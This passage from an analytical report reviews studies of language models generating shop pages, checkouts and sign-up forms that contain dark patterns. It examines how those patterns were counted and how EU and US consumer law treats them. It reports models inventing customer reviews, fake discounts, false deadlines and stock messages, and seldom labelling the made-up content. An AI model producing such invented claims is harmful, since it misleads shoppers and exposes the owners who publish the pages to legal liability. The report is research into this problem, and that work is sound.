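This differs from the shoe shop, where social engineering was the most common strategy on the final pages. Part of the reason must be that there were no endorsements and no whole pages. A banner has room for a "limited time" message, but a login form has little room beyond its fields and buttons, so the easiest way to push someone there is to make one button brighter.

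The nine rules set ordinary business targets for an online shop, such as larger orders and returning visitors, and included no instruction to deceive users. The models always received all nine together, so the experiment cannot show which rules led to the deceptive patterns, or whether a single sentence about conversion would have been enough to produce them.

### Do reasoning models deceive more?

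All four models produced many deceptive patterns, though at different rates. The table gives the number of affected components for each model, then the counts for each strategy.

| Model | With a pattern (of 270) | Rate | Interface interference | Social engineering | Forced action | Sneaking | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 125 | 46.3% | 101 | 14 | 44 | 8 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 151 | 55.9% | 122 | 49 | 35 | 12 | 1 |
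| Grok 3 Beta | 163 | 60.4% | 139 | 35 | 55 | 11 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 164 | 60.7% | 150 | 47 | 21 | 7 | 7 |

(The strategy counts add up to 887, fewer than the 1,061 instances in the three conditions. Probably the researchers counted each strategy at most once per component here.)

Because four models make six pairs to compare, the researchers lowered their significance threshold to 0.0083. Only the differences between DeepSeek and Gemini (p = 0.0008) and between DeepSeek and Grok (p = 0.0010) were significant. The difference between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 was above the threshold (p = 0.025), and there were no significant differences among GPT-4.1, Grok and Gemini.

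DeepSeek's rate was lower overall, but not for every type of pattern. It used far less social engineering, such as urgent messages, and less interface interference than the other models. However, it used more forced action, such as compulsory sign-ups, than GPT-4.1 or Gemini, and about as much obstruction as Grok. The designers recorded obstruction only once in GPT-4.1's 270 components.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Beta had the highest rates. Chen and colleagues describe both as reasoning-oriented models, meaning models trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. As an explanation for the ranking, they suggest that models optimized for complex reasoning may also be more capable of sophisticated or multi-step deception. They cite earlier research in which step-by-step reasoning strengthened a model's capacity to deceive.

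Four models are far too few to test whether reasoning makes a difference. If it made none and the ranking were random, the two reasoning models would still take the top two places one time in six. The models also differ in their makers, training data and post-training, any of which could affect how they design a sign-up form. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI describes on its product page as its "smartest non-reasoning model", was not significantly below either reasoning model.

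A more basic problem is that Grok 3 Beta may not have been reasoning at all. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the announcement that Chen and colleagues cite for the model, calls the reasoning models Grok 3 (Think) and Grok 3 mini (Think), which users switch on by pressing a "Think" button. It lists results for "Grok 3 Beta" in a comparison of models with reasoning turned off. Apidog's *Reasoning*, an April 2025 copy of the guide for programmers, states that `grok-3-beta` does not support reasoning. Oracle's cloud documentation, *xAI Grok 3*, also lists the model as having no reasoning.

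Chen and colleagues don't specify which mode they used. If they requested Grok 3 Beta through xAI's programming interface, as the model's name suggests, Gemini was the only reasoning model of the four. Gemini's rate was 60.7%, and a model that did not reason had a rate of 60.4%, so the pattern the explanation was meant to account for would disappear.

The proposed mechanism also fits poorly with what the models built. Multi-step planning might help a model design a cancellation process that wears the customer down over several screens, but most of the patterns in this study were much simpler. Making a button orange or leaving out a sentence about how the shop uses email addresses takes little planning. Running the same model with its reasoning switched on and off could test directly whether reasoning matters, but this study did not do that.

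### The first version and its smaller numbers

*Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, February 2025) reported an earlier, smaller version of the study. Four models each generated two versions of 13 component types under each of three conditions, for a total of 312 components. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and CodeLlama, Meta's programming model. Three designers looked at screenshots, without any design rationales, and found deceptive patterns in 115 components (37%).

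Between the two versions, the researchers changed the models, the list of components, the instructions and the scheme for classifying patterns. They also added the rationales, which gave the designers more to find. The rise to 55.8% therefore doesn't show that models became more deceptive within a year. The ranking of the components did carry over. Newsletter sign-ups (92%), discount offers (88%), membership sign-ups (75%) and sales banners (67%) ranked highest in the first version, while search and order tracking rarely or never contained a pattern. The ranking is one of the more robust results in this literature because the same kind of component leads the list with different models and a different scheme.

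The first version found no significant effect of business interests. It used a prompt requesting designs "with the interests of the company in mind", with conversion rate, basket size and number of purchases as examples. With this prompt, 40.4% of components were affected, compared with 36.5% at baseline (p = 0.67). But each condition had only 104 components, so the result is compatible with a change between a fall of about 9 percentage points and a rise of about 17, a range that includes the larger study's increase of 15.8 points. The larger study's nine detailed rules may have influenced the models more than the single sentence did, or the first study may have been too small to detect the same effect.

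The baseline prompt in the early version told the models to make each component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website widget", to write finished text instead of placeholders, and to add design elements that the description did not mention. A model that follows these instructions will copy what real shops do, including the parts that customers dislike, and will have to invent an offer for its banner. A user who asks a chatbot for a sign-up form usually gives no such instructions, so the baseline rate in that version may not apply exactly to ordinary requests.

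Ordinary requests also increasingly go to other tools. Many people who can't program now build sites with coding assistants or services that turn a description into a finished layout, and newer models have replaced the four in the larger study. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a research statement published in June 2026, Lin proposes auditing three kinds of tool, with Cursor, v0 and Framer as examples. Lin plans to collect 600 designs under four types of prompt, including a neutral one and one that asks for conversion and retention. The audit would weight each pattern by the harm it could do, so that a sneaked-in charge counts five times as much as a guilt-inducing refusal button. The statement contains no results.

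## How much depends on what the researchers counted as deceptive?

Only six of the 20 first-round pages in the shoe-shop study contained a deceptive pattern, compared with more than half of the baseline components in the study by Chen and colleagues, even though a page has more room for patterns than a component.

The gap looks smaller if one splits the pages by type. Five of the ten first-round product pages had a pattern, compared with 61% of the product lists in the component study (across its three conditions). Ten pages are too few to tell those rates apart. The mismatch is in the checkouts, only one of which had a pattern among the ten in the first round. A checkout is roughly a shopping cart, a shipping form and some kind of sign-up, and the component study found patterns in 51% of carts, 22% of shipping components and 82% of account-creation forms.

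The coding rules probably explain much of this. In the component study, a checkout could count as having two deceptive patterns if it had a bright "Subscribe" button and asked for an email address without explaining what the shop would do with it. None of the 16 types of pattern that Krauß and colleagues recorded covers missing information. ChatGPT is unlikely to have put a privacy notice on all ten newsletter forms unasked, so the coders presumably did not count a missing notice as a pattern.

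### The bright button

Emotive button colours, which Chen and colleagues call "color psychology", make up 226 of the 1,061 instances in the component study, more than a fifth. Bright buttons attract clicks, and the models' rationales sometimes included this as the reason for the colour. But most web pages have one button that stands out, because designers learn to make the main action easy to find.

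Whether the colour is unfair depends on what the visitor came to do. In the first version of the study, the designers objected to brighter or green buttons in 11 cases, including "Keep Membership" on a cancellation form and "Add to Cart" on a product page. Someone who opens a cancellation form has already decided to leave, and a green "Keep Membership" button steers her away from that decision. A shopper on a product page may simply be looking for the "Add to Cart" button, so the same green doesn't seem to work against him.

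Colour codes also rose between the two versions, from 18 in 312 components (6%) to 226 in 1,080 (21%). The 18 in the first version were those 11 buttons, six links to terms or privacy policies in colours so faint that they seemed unclickable, and one price in a colour that suggested a discount.

The increase may be partly due to the new models, the new classification scheme and the design rationales, which were requested only in the second version. A model asked to explain an orange button will give some reason, and a common one in writing about web design is that orange gets noticed. Without that explanation, the same button might have been classed as ordinary, so the count partly depends on how models write about colour.

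### The missing privacy notice

Another 114 instances are forms that collect personal details without a privacy notice. This category changed less between the two versions than colour did. In the first version, 24 components (8%) were sign-ups without terms of service or a privacy policy, compared with 11% in the second.

A component is only part of a page. A live shop might put the notice in the footer, or on the next screen before the customer submits anything. The model had to produce a sign-up form, and there was no surrounding website for the designers to check.

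In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) studied how data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, let Californians request a copy of their data. On each of 100 brokers' websites, one annotator followed the whole process up to the final submission and recorded the screen, because some patterns only appear over several steps. The annotators could also take the rest of the site into account. If a privacy policy told consumers to email their requests but gave no address next to that instruction, the classification would depend on whether the address appeared elsewhere in the document. Researchers can't make that check when they have only a single generated component.

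Sun and colleagues also used a stricter test than checking for features on a list. Their annotators first asked whether the design violated a reasonable expectation of clarity and simplicity. If it did, they identified how it impaired what the user was trying to do, since friction alone was not enough. The green "Keep Membership" button would probably fail this test, because it favours one of two choices that should be equally easy. The "Add to Cart" button would probably pass. The missing notice would fail if the whole site lacked one, but one component isn't enough to tell. Sun and colleagues concede that their test leaves some cases ambiguous. For example, an identity check can be a necessary safeguard in one setting and a disproportionate barrier in another.

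### Recounting without the disputed codes

Taking out the disputed codes changes the component study's results as follows.

| Codes left out | Interface interference, share of instances | Components with a pattern (of 1,080) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 671 of 1,061 (63%) | 603 (56%) |
| Colour | 445 of 835 (53%) | at least 377 (35%) |
| Colour and missing privacy notice | 331 of 721 (46%) | at least 263 (24%) |

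Interface interference remains the most common strategy with or without the colour code. The share of affected components is harder to recompute because the published totals don't show how many components were counted only for their colours. A sign-up form with an orange button and no close button would still count as affected without the colour code, but one whose only fault was the orange button would not. The number of affected components would fall between 377, if each of the 226 colour codes was the only code in its component, and 603, if every colour code shared its component with some other code.

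The true number is probably well above the minimum, since affected components averaged 1.76 instances each. Finding it requires the labels for each component. Chen and colleagues link to a dataset on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, and if it includes those labels, the recount would be simple. Until someone does it, the "over half" figure depends on one particular coding scheme, and a reader who doesn't consider an orange button deceptive could put the share anywhere from about a third to a little over half.

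### What the prompts presupposed

The prompt in the component study included a question about what triggers the component. This question fits a dialog that pops up better than a search bar that is simply part of the page, so it suggests that the component appears in response to something. The question was in the system prompt, so each model had it in context while writing both the code and the explanation.

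Without JavaScript, nothing in the code determined when a membership form would appear, so whether it counts as forced registration depends partly on the model's answer about when to show it. A shop owner who copied only the HTML would have to decide that for herself. In such cases the pattern is in the model's proposal, and it reaches customers only if someone follows that proposal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that forced registration may have been so frequent in their study because the prompt asked about triggers.

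The same applies, to a lesser extent, to designs with "no way back". A missing close button traps the visitor if the form covers the page, but not if the form is its own page with the shop's menu above it. The triggers question can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the first version, designers who saw only screenshots, with no rationales, still recorded 41 missing close buttons on sign-up forms and other pop-ups. However, they also had to judge from a picture of an isolated component whether it would cover anything.

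That version asked for close likenesses of real shop widgets, which may also have had an effect. The designers found ten countdown timers, although the models could use only HTML and CSS. Most of these presumably showed a fixed time, so the models had copied the look of a flash sale without a working timer.

In the shoe shop, the pressure came from repeated requests. Krauß and colleagues judged whether a prompt was neutral by its wording, so a second request for more sales can count as neutral just as the first did. But the second request also implies that the previous page did not sell enough. ChatGPT could not improve the shoe or lower its production cost. It could only change the page, and it may already have made some of the honest changes, such as a clearer layout.

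ChatGPT suggested some incentives that a shop can honour, such as free shipping, so the paper goes too far in claiming that it treated deceptive patterns as "the only possible way" to reach the shop's goals. The published counts also can't show whether a single request for more sales would have been enough to produce deceptive patterns, because the team coded the first and third pages but not the second. The researchers collected the second pages and released their raw data, so somebody could still find out. The setup is realistic, since shop owners do ask for more sales repeatedly, but the result applies to what ChatGPT built after two such requests.

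### Fake reviews or sample text?

The Schu had no customers, so the model had to invent every review of it. One could argue that these reviews were only placeholder text in an unfinished draft, and that they deceived nobody because nobody could buy the shoe. On this view, Krauß and colleagues counted placeholder text as deceptive.

If the reviews were only filler, however, some would probably appear on the first pages too, because a product page needs text whether or not anyone has mentioned sales. The coders found no testimonials on the 20 first pages and 11 on the third pages, after the participants had asked for more sales. The low-stock messages are even harder to explain as filler, because a page looks complete without them.

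Sample text also has to be recognisable as sample text, and ChatGPT seldom labelled the content it had made up. It usually explained how the code worked, and in one session it told the user to copy the code into a file and open it in a browser. Chen and colleagues describe similar behaviour, with a model presenting a sign-up page "you can use right away".

Krauß and colleagues sorted 11 of ChatGPT's remarks under "data validity" and nine under "data variety", but did not explain these labels. In some of these remarks, ChatGPT may have told users to replace sample data, but of the four faint hints the researchers reported, only one mentioned replacing the reviews. Three participants called the reviews or review counts on their own pages fake or false, so they evidently did not see them as just sample data.

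The objection is still right that an invented review deceives no one until the shop publishes it, and the owner may delete it first. The counts therefore describe pages that would deceive customers if the owner used them unchanged. Neither study measured how often owners do that.

### How well the coders agreed

The designers in the component study disagreed a good deal at first. In a follow-up experiment with 216 new components, three of the same designers reached an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82. This measure compares the coders' actual disagreement with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

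α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Since a component can have several patterns, Chen and colleagues measured disagreement with the Jaccard distance, which is the share of the labels used by either of two designers that only one of them used. If one designer records a bright button and a missing notice, and another records only the bright button, they share one label out of two, so the distance is 0.5. An alpha of 0.82 means that the designers disagreed 18% as much as chance would predict. Researchers usually consider 0.8 or more reliable.

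The designers' high agreement is a good result, but it shows only that they applied their rules consistently. If the rules count an orange button as deceptive, three designers who have discussed the rules at length will all count it, and alpha will be high. The majority rule in the follow-up has the same limit. It kept a pattern if at least two of the three designers recorded it for the same component, which removes one person's odd judgements but keeps any doubtful judgement that two designers share.

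In the first version, the count depended partly on the outcome of a disagreement between designers over a category called disparate treatment, which covered designs that favour one group of users when their actions suit the company. One designer thought the category could not apply, since each component was generated alone and there were no groups to compare. Another pointed to discounts available only to new or departing customers. The category stayed and accounted for 11 instances. Eight of these were offers that many shoppers would call ordinary discounts, such as 10% off for joining a membership or newsletter.

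Krauß and colleagues coded by consensus instead. Three authors met online, with one sharing a screen and leading the discussion, and talked until they agreed on every code. A researcher then checked that they had used the codes consistently. This process can catch mistakes that a lone coder would miss, but a confident colleague can sway the others, and there are no independent judgements from which to calculate an agreement figure. The paper also does not mention hiding from the coders whether a page came from the first or the third round. This hardly matters for a countdown timer, but it might for visual prominence, because a coder who expects the third page to be pushier may notice its colours more.

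### What survives a strict definition

The shoe-shop result holds up well. The table starts with the full counts and removes one disputed group of patterns at a time. The first group is the four patterns that the team added to the ontology, which Krauß and colleagues themselves call "arguable". (They meant to add only patterns that appeared more than three times, but their results list fabricated comparisons just twice.)

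| Patterns counted | First pages | Third pages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 101 |
| Without the four added patterns | 5 | 71 |
| Also without visual prominence | 1 | 54 |
| Also without invented reviews, deadlines, and stock and demand messages | 1 | 17 |

Even if the placeholder objection is accepted in full, as in the last row, the count still rises from 1 to 17 after the requests for more sales. The remaining patterns include five forced registrations, three pre-ticked boxes or similar defaults, and three cases of nagging. These counts are small, and some pages may have no deceptive patterns left, so the claim that every page contained one might not hold.

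The component study's ranking partly holds under a stricter definition of deceptive. Discount offers and sales banners were near the top of the first version's list mainly because of urgent messages and countdowns, which have little to do with colour or privacy notices. Newsletter and membership sign-ups ranked high largely because of missing information and missing close buttons, so a reader who doesn't count either as deceptive would move them well down the list.

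The effect of the business rules is less certain. Without the individual labels, nobody can tell how many of the 57 additional affected components were counted only because of a brighter button. The 31 additional instances of social engineering would still count even if colour differences were not treated as deceptive.

The strictest definition would count only designs that create a false belief. The first version had a label for this, "deceptive", and the designers applied it to five of the 312 components: two discounts with no original price, two checkouts with unpriced extras, and one price in a colour that suggested a sale. The number is small largely because of how they divided up the labels. They also found 19 messages such as "flash sale" or "limited offer" with no end date, for products that nobody was selling, but recorded these as covert influence and hidden information.

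## Which of these patterns state a falsehood, and what does the law say about them?

Some of these patterns make a false claim, such as a countdown to the end of an offer that does not exist, while others, such as a pre-ticked newsletter box, make no claim. Krauß and colleagues did not sort their patterns this way. The grouping below applies the distinction to their counts for the 20 third-round pages, and a few of the patterns could go in either group.

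| Rests on an invented claim | Third pages | Works without one | Third pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake discount | 18 | Visual prominence | 17 |
| Testimonials | 11 | First-place positioning | 6 |
| Limited-time message | 11 | Forced registration | 5 |
| Low-stock message | 7 | Disguised sign-up | 4 |
| High-demand message | 6 | Bad defaults | 3 |
| Countdown timer | 2 | Nagging | 3 |
| Fake data comparison | 2 | Confirmshaming | 2 |
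| | | Pressured selling | 2 |
| | | Price comparison prevention | 2 |
| **Total** | **57** | **Total** | **44** |

(The study's four most common patterns also add up to 57, but that is a coincidence. One of the four is visual prominence, which makes no claim.)

The first pages contained no invented claims and eight instances of the other patterns. After the two requests for more sales, invented claims rose to 57 and instances of the other patterns to 44.

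A ban on false statements alone would cover the first group but not the second, which depends on how the page is arranged. If an owner deleted every invented review, deadline and discount from the third-round pages, about two deceptive patterns per page would remain, such as a compulsory account or competing shoes that ChatGPT had made smaller on the page.

### True deadlines and silent tricks

The table sorts the patterns as ChatGPT generated them, when no facts supported their claims. The owner could make some of the claims true afterwards. The 13 deadlines and countdowns would be true if the owner ended the offer at the stated time. A discount is harder to make true because the shop must first have sold the shoe at the higher price, and a testimonial from an invented customer can't be made true at all.

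If a shop ends its discount on Sunday night, and chose Sunday only to hurry people, the deadline is still true. Even a customer who knows why the shop set it has a reason to buy by Sunday, because she will pay more on Monday. This is pressure, but it is hard to call it deception. If the shop starts the same discount again on Monday morning, every sentence on the page was accurate, but a customer who read "ends Sunday" would reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that waiting would cost her money.

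Some patterns in the second group also create false beliefs. A customer who overlooks a disguised sign-up thinks he is only buying shoes, although no sentence on the page is false. In session 130, ChatGPT invented the vague price range that made the other brands hard to compare, so this instance of price comparison prevention could belong in the first group instead.

Confirmshaming can state a falsehood without deceiving anyone. The law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives the example of a button reading "I don't like good deals", which people must click to leave a mailing list. That statement is false for nearly everyone who clicks the button.

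### Invented claims under EU law

The main EU law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, whose rules each member state writes into its own national law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, explains that the directive applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, including traders based elsewhere.

The directive has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One entry bans rushing consumers into a decision by falsely stating that a product, or an offer on particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time. The 13 deadlines and countdowns closely fit this description. Entries that took effect in 2022 ban false consumer reviews and endorsements, as well as claims that reviews come from real buyers when no reasonable steps were taken to check. The 11 testimonials would probably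 violate either ban.

Fake discounts, the most common pattern, also fall under the Price Indication Directive. A shop that announces a price cut must generally show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. If The Schu has always cost €80, the shop cannot present that price as 20% off €100.

False claims about stock and demand come under the directive's general ban on misleading actions, because the blacklist has no specific entry for them. An authority would therefore have to show that the claim was false and that it was likely to change the average consumer's decision. The second part is probably not difficult to show for "Only 2 left", since the message has no other purpose.

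Krauß and colleagues write that several of their patterns violated European law, and single out the fake reviews. But the directive governs what traders do to consumers, so a draft on a participant's computer breaks no consumer law until a shop puts it online.

Under EU law, a practice can also be misleading even if the information it gives is factually accurate. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the same rule in the new proposal. The shop that restarts its discount every Monday could therefore be in breach without making a false statement.

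Leaving out material information is unlawful too, if the omission is likely to change what the consumer decides. This rule could cover some of the patterns Chen and colleagues found, such as the checkout in their earlier study that offered gift wrapping without stating the price. It less clearly covers a high rating shown without the number of reviews, because someone would have to argue that the average shopper needed that number.

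### Is the ticked newsletter box illegal?

For the second group, the legal answer depends much more on detail. The pre-ticked box involves at least three EU laws.

The Consumer Rights Directive requires a shop to get the customer's express consent to any payment beyond the main price. If the shop infers consent from a pre-ticked box, the customer can get the extra payment back. The rule would cover a pre-ticked box for shipping insurance, but not one for a newsletter, which is free.

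Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person must give consent through a clear affirmative act when a business relies on it to use their personal data. The regulation's preamble specifically excludes pre-ticked boxes as a form of consent. The EU's Court of Justice applied the same principle in 2019 in the Planet49 case, which concerned a pre-ticked box for cookies.

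However, the shop doesn't always need consent. Under the ePrivacy Directive, it may send existing customers marketing emails about its own similar products if they had a clear and easy chance to refuse, both when they gave their address and in every later message. Legal 500 describes the same exception in the new proposal. Someone who bought The Schu and overlooked the tick might therefore lawfully receive emails about other shoes, if the box was obvious enough to count as a chance to refuse. A box hidden among the delivery options probably would not count.

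No comparable rule covers visual prominence. Under the general clause of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour. A regulator could use this clause against an extreme layout, but would struggle to show that a blue border around a shoe materially distorts that behaviour.

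Article 25 of the Digital Services Act looks like a better fit because it bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers. A shoe shop that sells its own stock is not a platform in this sense. Chen and colleagues mention the act as though it prohibited deceptive interfaces in general.

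### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and move its main rules into a regulation. A regulation applies in all 27 member states without each having to pass its own version.

Article 10, the central provision for interfaces, would ban any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles that of the Digital Services Act, but it would apply to the shoe shop as well as to platforms. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that the law would regulate how businesses design their websites and apps as well as what they say on them. This distinction between design and statements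 corresponds closely to the two halves of the table.

The proposal would also add a blacklist of dark patterns, so an authority would not have to prove harm in each case, according to Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*, a Romanian news report on a leaked draft. The draft listed ten practices, including false claims about availability or popularity, which would settle the legal status of the 13 stock and demand messages. It also listed practices that need no false claim, such as presenting refusal as the wrong choice and repeatedly pressing consumers to change a choice they had already made. These would cover the two cases of confirmshaming and perhaps the three of nagging.

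It is less clear whether the ban would cover the ticked newsletter box. Lewis Silkin's briefing and Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) both describe the ban as covering default options that consumers have to reject, such as pre-ticked boxes. According to the longer summary on Legal 500, the ban applies only if the default implies consent to pay for an additional product, a different quantity or a different product. The leaked draft was similarly limited to preselected options that add products or quantities. If the narrower reading is correct, the blacklist would not cover a free newsletter, so it would miss most or all of the seven bad defaults and disguised sign-ups in the shoe-shop study.

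Visual prominence, first-place positioning, forced registration and pressured selling have no obvious counterpart in these accounts of the blacklist. Together they make up 30 of the 44 instances in the second group. Article 10's general ban could still apply, but a regulator would have to show that the particular design was likely to manipulate consumers or distort their behaviour. Forcing shoppers to create an account during checkout might meet that standard. Putting the shop's own shoe first probably would not, and there seems little reason why it should, since physical shops also put their own products in the window.

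The Commission could add patterns to the blacklist later without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but want it to cover the entire list of unfair practices, including those in physical shops. An updatable list would be useful if language models started producing tricks that nobody has named yet. It would do little about a bright button, because that design is already familiar and the difficulty is deciding when it becomes unfair.

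The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only for widespread infringements with an EU dimension, so a small shoe shop would normally deal with its national authority. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, a short time for such extensive redesign.

The proposal is not law yet. In early December 2026, Kennedy van der Laan noted that it still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, so the details may change. Until it passes, the 2005 directive remains in force.

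### The same page in the United States

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans both deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and the invented claims fit that definition. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh, a test that few bright buttons would meet.

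A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating or selling reviews and testimonials by people who do not exist or never used the product. When the FTC announced the rule, it gave AI-generated fake reviews as an example. A business also breaks the rule if it publishes a testimonial about its own product that it knew or should have known was false, and it would struggle to claim ignorance if the product has never had a customer.

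The pre-ticked newsletter box is mostly unproblematic under US federal law, because the CAN-SPAM Act lets businesses send marketing emails without prior consent as long as recipients can opt out. The same generated checkout could be lawful for a shop in Ohio and unlawful for one in Berlin, and a request for "a checkout with a newsletter sign-up" doesn't include the shop's location.

State law can be stricter. As Chen and colleagues note, the California Privacy Rights Act of 2020 defines "dark pattern" and prohibits businesses from using one to obtain a user's consent. The definition is based on how the interface affects the user's choice, so a business could not defend itself by arguing that nobody meant to manipulate anyone. But the act covers only businesses that are above a certain size or deal heavily in personal data, so it probably would not apply to the shoe shop.

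Paid subscriptions get more attention from federal regulators. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires sellers to disclose the terms of a recurring charge, obtain express informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charge. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. That same month, Chegg, an education company, settled a case about cancellation for $7.5 million.

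The FTC had also adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required businesses to make cancelling as easy as signing up. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the rule days before its main provisions were to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of its economic effects. The 2010 act still applies, but its requirement for a "simple" way to cancel is more open to interpretation than the rule was. A generated form that gave members no way to finish cancelling would be hard to defend under the act, but a form with a green "Keep Membership" button next to a working grey cancel button might be acceptable.

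### Who answers for a page that a model wrote?

Most participants in the shoe-shop study held whoever wrote the prompts responsible for the design. Under consumer law, responsibility falls first on the trader who uses the page to sell something. It makes little difference to the customer whether that trader wrote the page, hired someone to write it or asked ChatGPT for it.

A trader in the EU cannot defend a false claim by saying it was an accident. In 2015, the Court of Justice ruled that UPC, a Hungarian cable company, could have committed a misleading practice by giving a customer the wrong end date for his contract, even though the error was unintentional and affected only him. An owner who published ChatGPT's invented deadline without noticing it would be in a similar position, although an authority might consider the lack of intent when setting a fine.

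The Digital Fairness Act proposal takes a similar approach to influencer marketing. According to Legal 500's summary, a business that pays for it could not exclude its own liability by contract, however much editorial freedom the influencer had. The provision does not concern language models, but it would be odd if a shop could avoid responsibility by delegating to software when it couldn't by delegating to a person.

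The developer's liability is less clear. The 2005 directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting in the name of or on behalf of a trader, which might extend to a freelancer who builds and runs a shop's checkout. A regulator would probably go after the shop, which might then try to recover its losses from the freelancer under their contract. For many generated pages, the owner writes the prompts, so this question does not arise.

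The company that provides the model is furthest from the shop's customer. When OpenAI sells its service to a shop, it is selling to another business. According to Legal 500, the Digital Fairness Act would not cover companies that sell only to other businesses, although business customers who need to comply might put pressure on their software suppliers. The EU's AI Act does apply to providers and bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An unwanted newsletter falls far short of significant harm. The ban is also difficult to apply to a finished page, which is ordinary HTML and no longer involves an AI system.

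In the United States, the FTC tried to hold a provider responsible in 2024, when it brought a case against Rytr. Rytr's AI writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input, with specifics that the user had never supplied. The order barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service. In December 2025, the FTC set the order aside, finding that the original complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr had offered a tool specifically for reviews, so the case against a general chatbot that adds a testimonial to a shoe page would presumably be weaker.

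The shop owner therefore bears most of the legal risk for text and layout that she may not have read closely. Krauß and colleagues found little research on the legal position of people who unknowingly publish deceptive generated content.

### The providers' own rules

Providers also regulate use by contract. OpenAI banned false comments and reviews under a rule against "intentionally deceiving or misleading others". Krauß and colleagues conclude that several of ChatGPT's designs directly violated this policy. The word "intentionally" makes that less certain, because the policy restricted users, and a participant who asked for more sales had not set out to deceive anyone when ChatGPT supplied the false reviews.

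Other companies had similar rules. Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy also listed fake reviews among the deceptive content that users may not generate, and that entry did not mention intent. Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI was more general and banned "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions". Companies revise such policies often, so these wordings are a better guide to the rules at the time of the shoe-shop study than to the terms for their newest models.

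All three policies apply more clearly to the patterns in the first half of the table than to those in the second. A fake review is clearly deceptive content, and a fake discount arguably is too. A pre-ticked box, a compulsory account or a competitor shown at a smaller size would count only if the provider read "deceptive" to include how a page is arranged.

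## Did the models learn these habits from the web?

Both main studies suggest that language models build deceptive shop pages because they learned from a web full of them. Krauß and colleagues write that their results "should not be surprising", since AI tends to mirror its training data. Chen and colleagues are less consistent, saying in one passage that models favour eye-catching elements "perhaps" because these are frequent in the training data, and in another that models "inevitably reflect" the biases of the text they learned from. Neither team examined any training data, which the companies behind these models do not publish.

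The idea is plausible, since human designers pick up deceptive patterns in much the same way. Krauß and colleagues cite Brignull's observation that designers copy what seems to work on successful sites. *Dark Patterns at Scale* found that more popular shops were more likely to contain deceptive patterns, so a designer or model that imitates well-known shops would encounter many of them. But the web has not yet been shown to be the cause. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* that generative AI often reproduces the dominant styles in its training data, but they consider it unclear how far this extends to web design.

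Models could also learn different habits from different parts of the web. In an example from Shin and colleagues, models chose a minimalist layout and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to be dense with information. Models that imitated Japanese websites would have produced a denser layout. These models may have followed the most common style worldwide, or what people have written about Japanese taste. In either case, the layout could still have come from the training data.

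### Five possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that a model learns from the code of many shop pages during pretraining and later reproduces what those pages usually contain.

The model could also have learned the tactics from marketing advice, such as blog posts about raising sign-ups. Developers often strip the code from web pages before training and keep only the readable text. This would remove a pre-ticked box or an orange button but keep an article recommending either one. Krauß and colleagues allow for both sources, mentioning web pages and online knowledge about the psychology behind the patterns.

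The models may also use these patterns to meet the goal in the prompt. If the user wants more sign-ups, a model may use any technique it has learned that would produce them, honest or not. Preference tuning might also contribute, if raters rewarded striking pages. The researchers may also have asked for the patterns indirectly by requesting a realistic shop.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
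| Page copying | Patterns appear about as often as in real shops and in a similar mix, whether or not the prompt mentions sales |
| Marketing advice | Patterns increase when the prompt resembles a marketing question, and they match the tactics that marketers write about |
| Pursuit of the goal | Patterns increase with any goal they would help, including goals that marketers do not write about |
| Preference tuning | Striking colours and layouts appear even without a sales goal, and less often in the same model before tuning |
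| Request for realism | Patterns become rarer when the prompt stops asking for a page like a real shop's |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A model might learn from advice articles that scarcity increases sales, and preference tuning might then make it more likely to act on a user's sales target.

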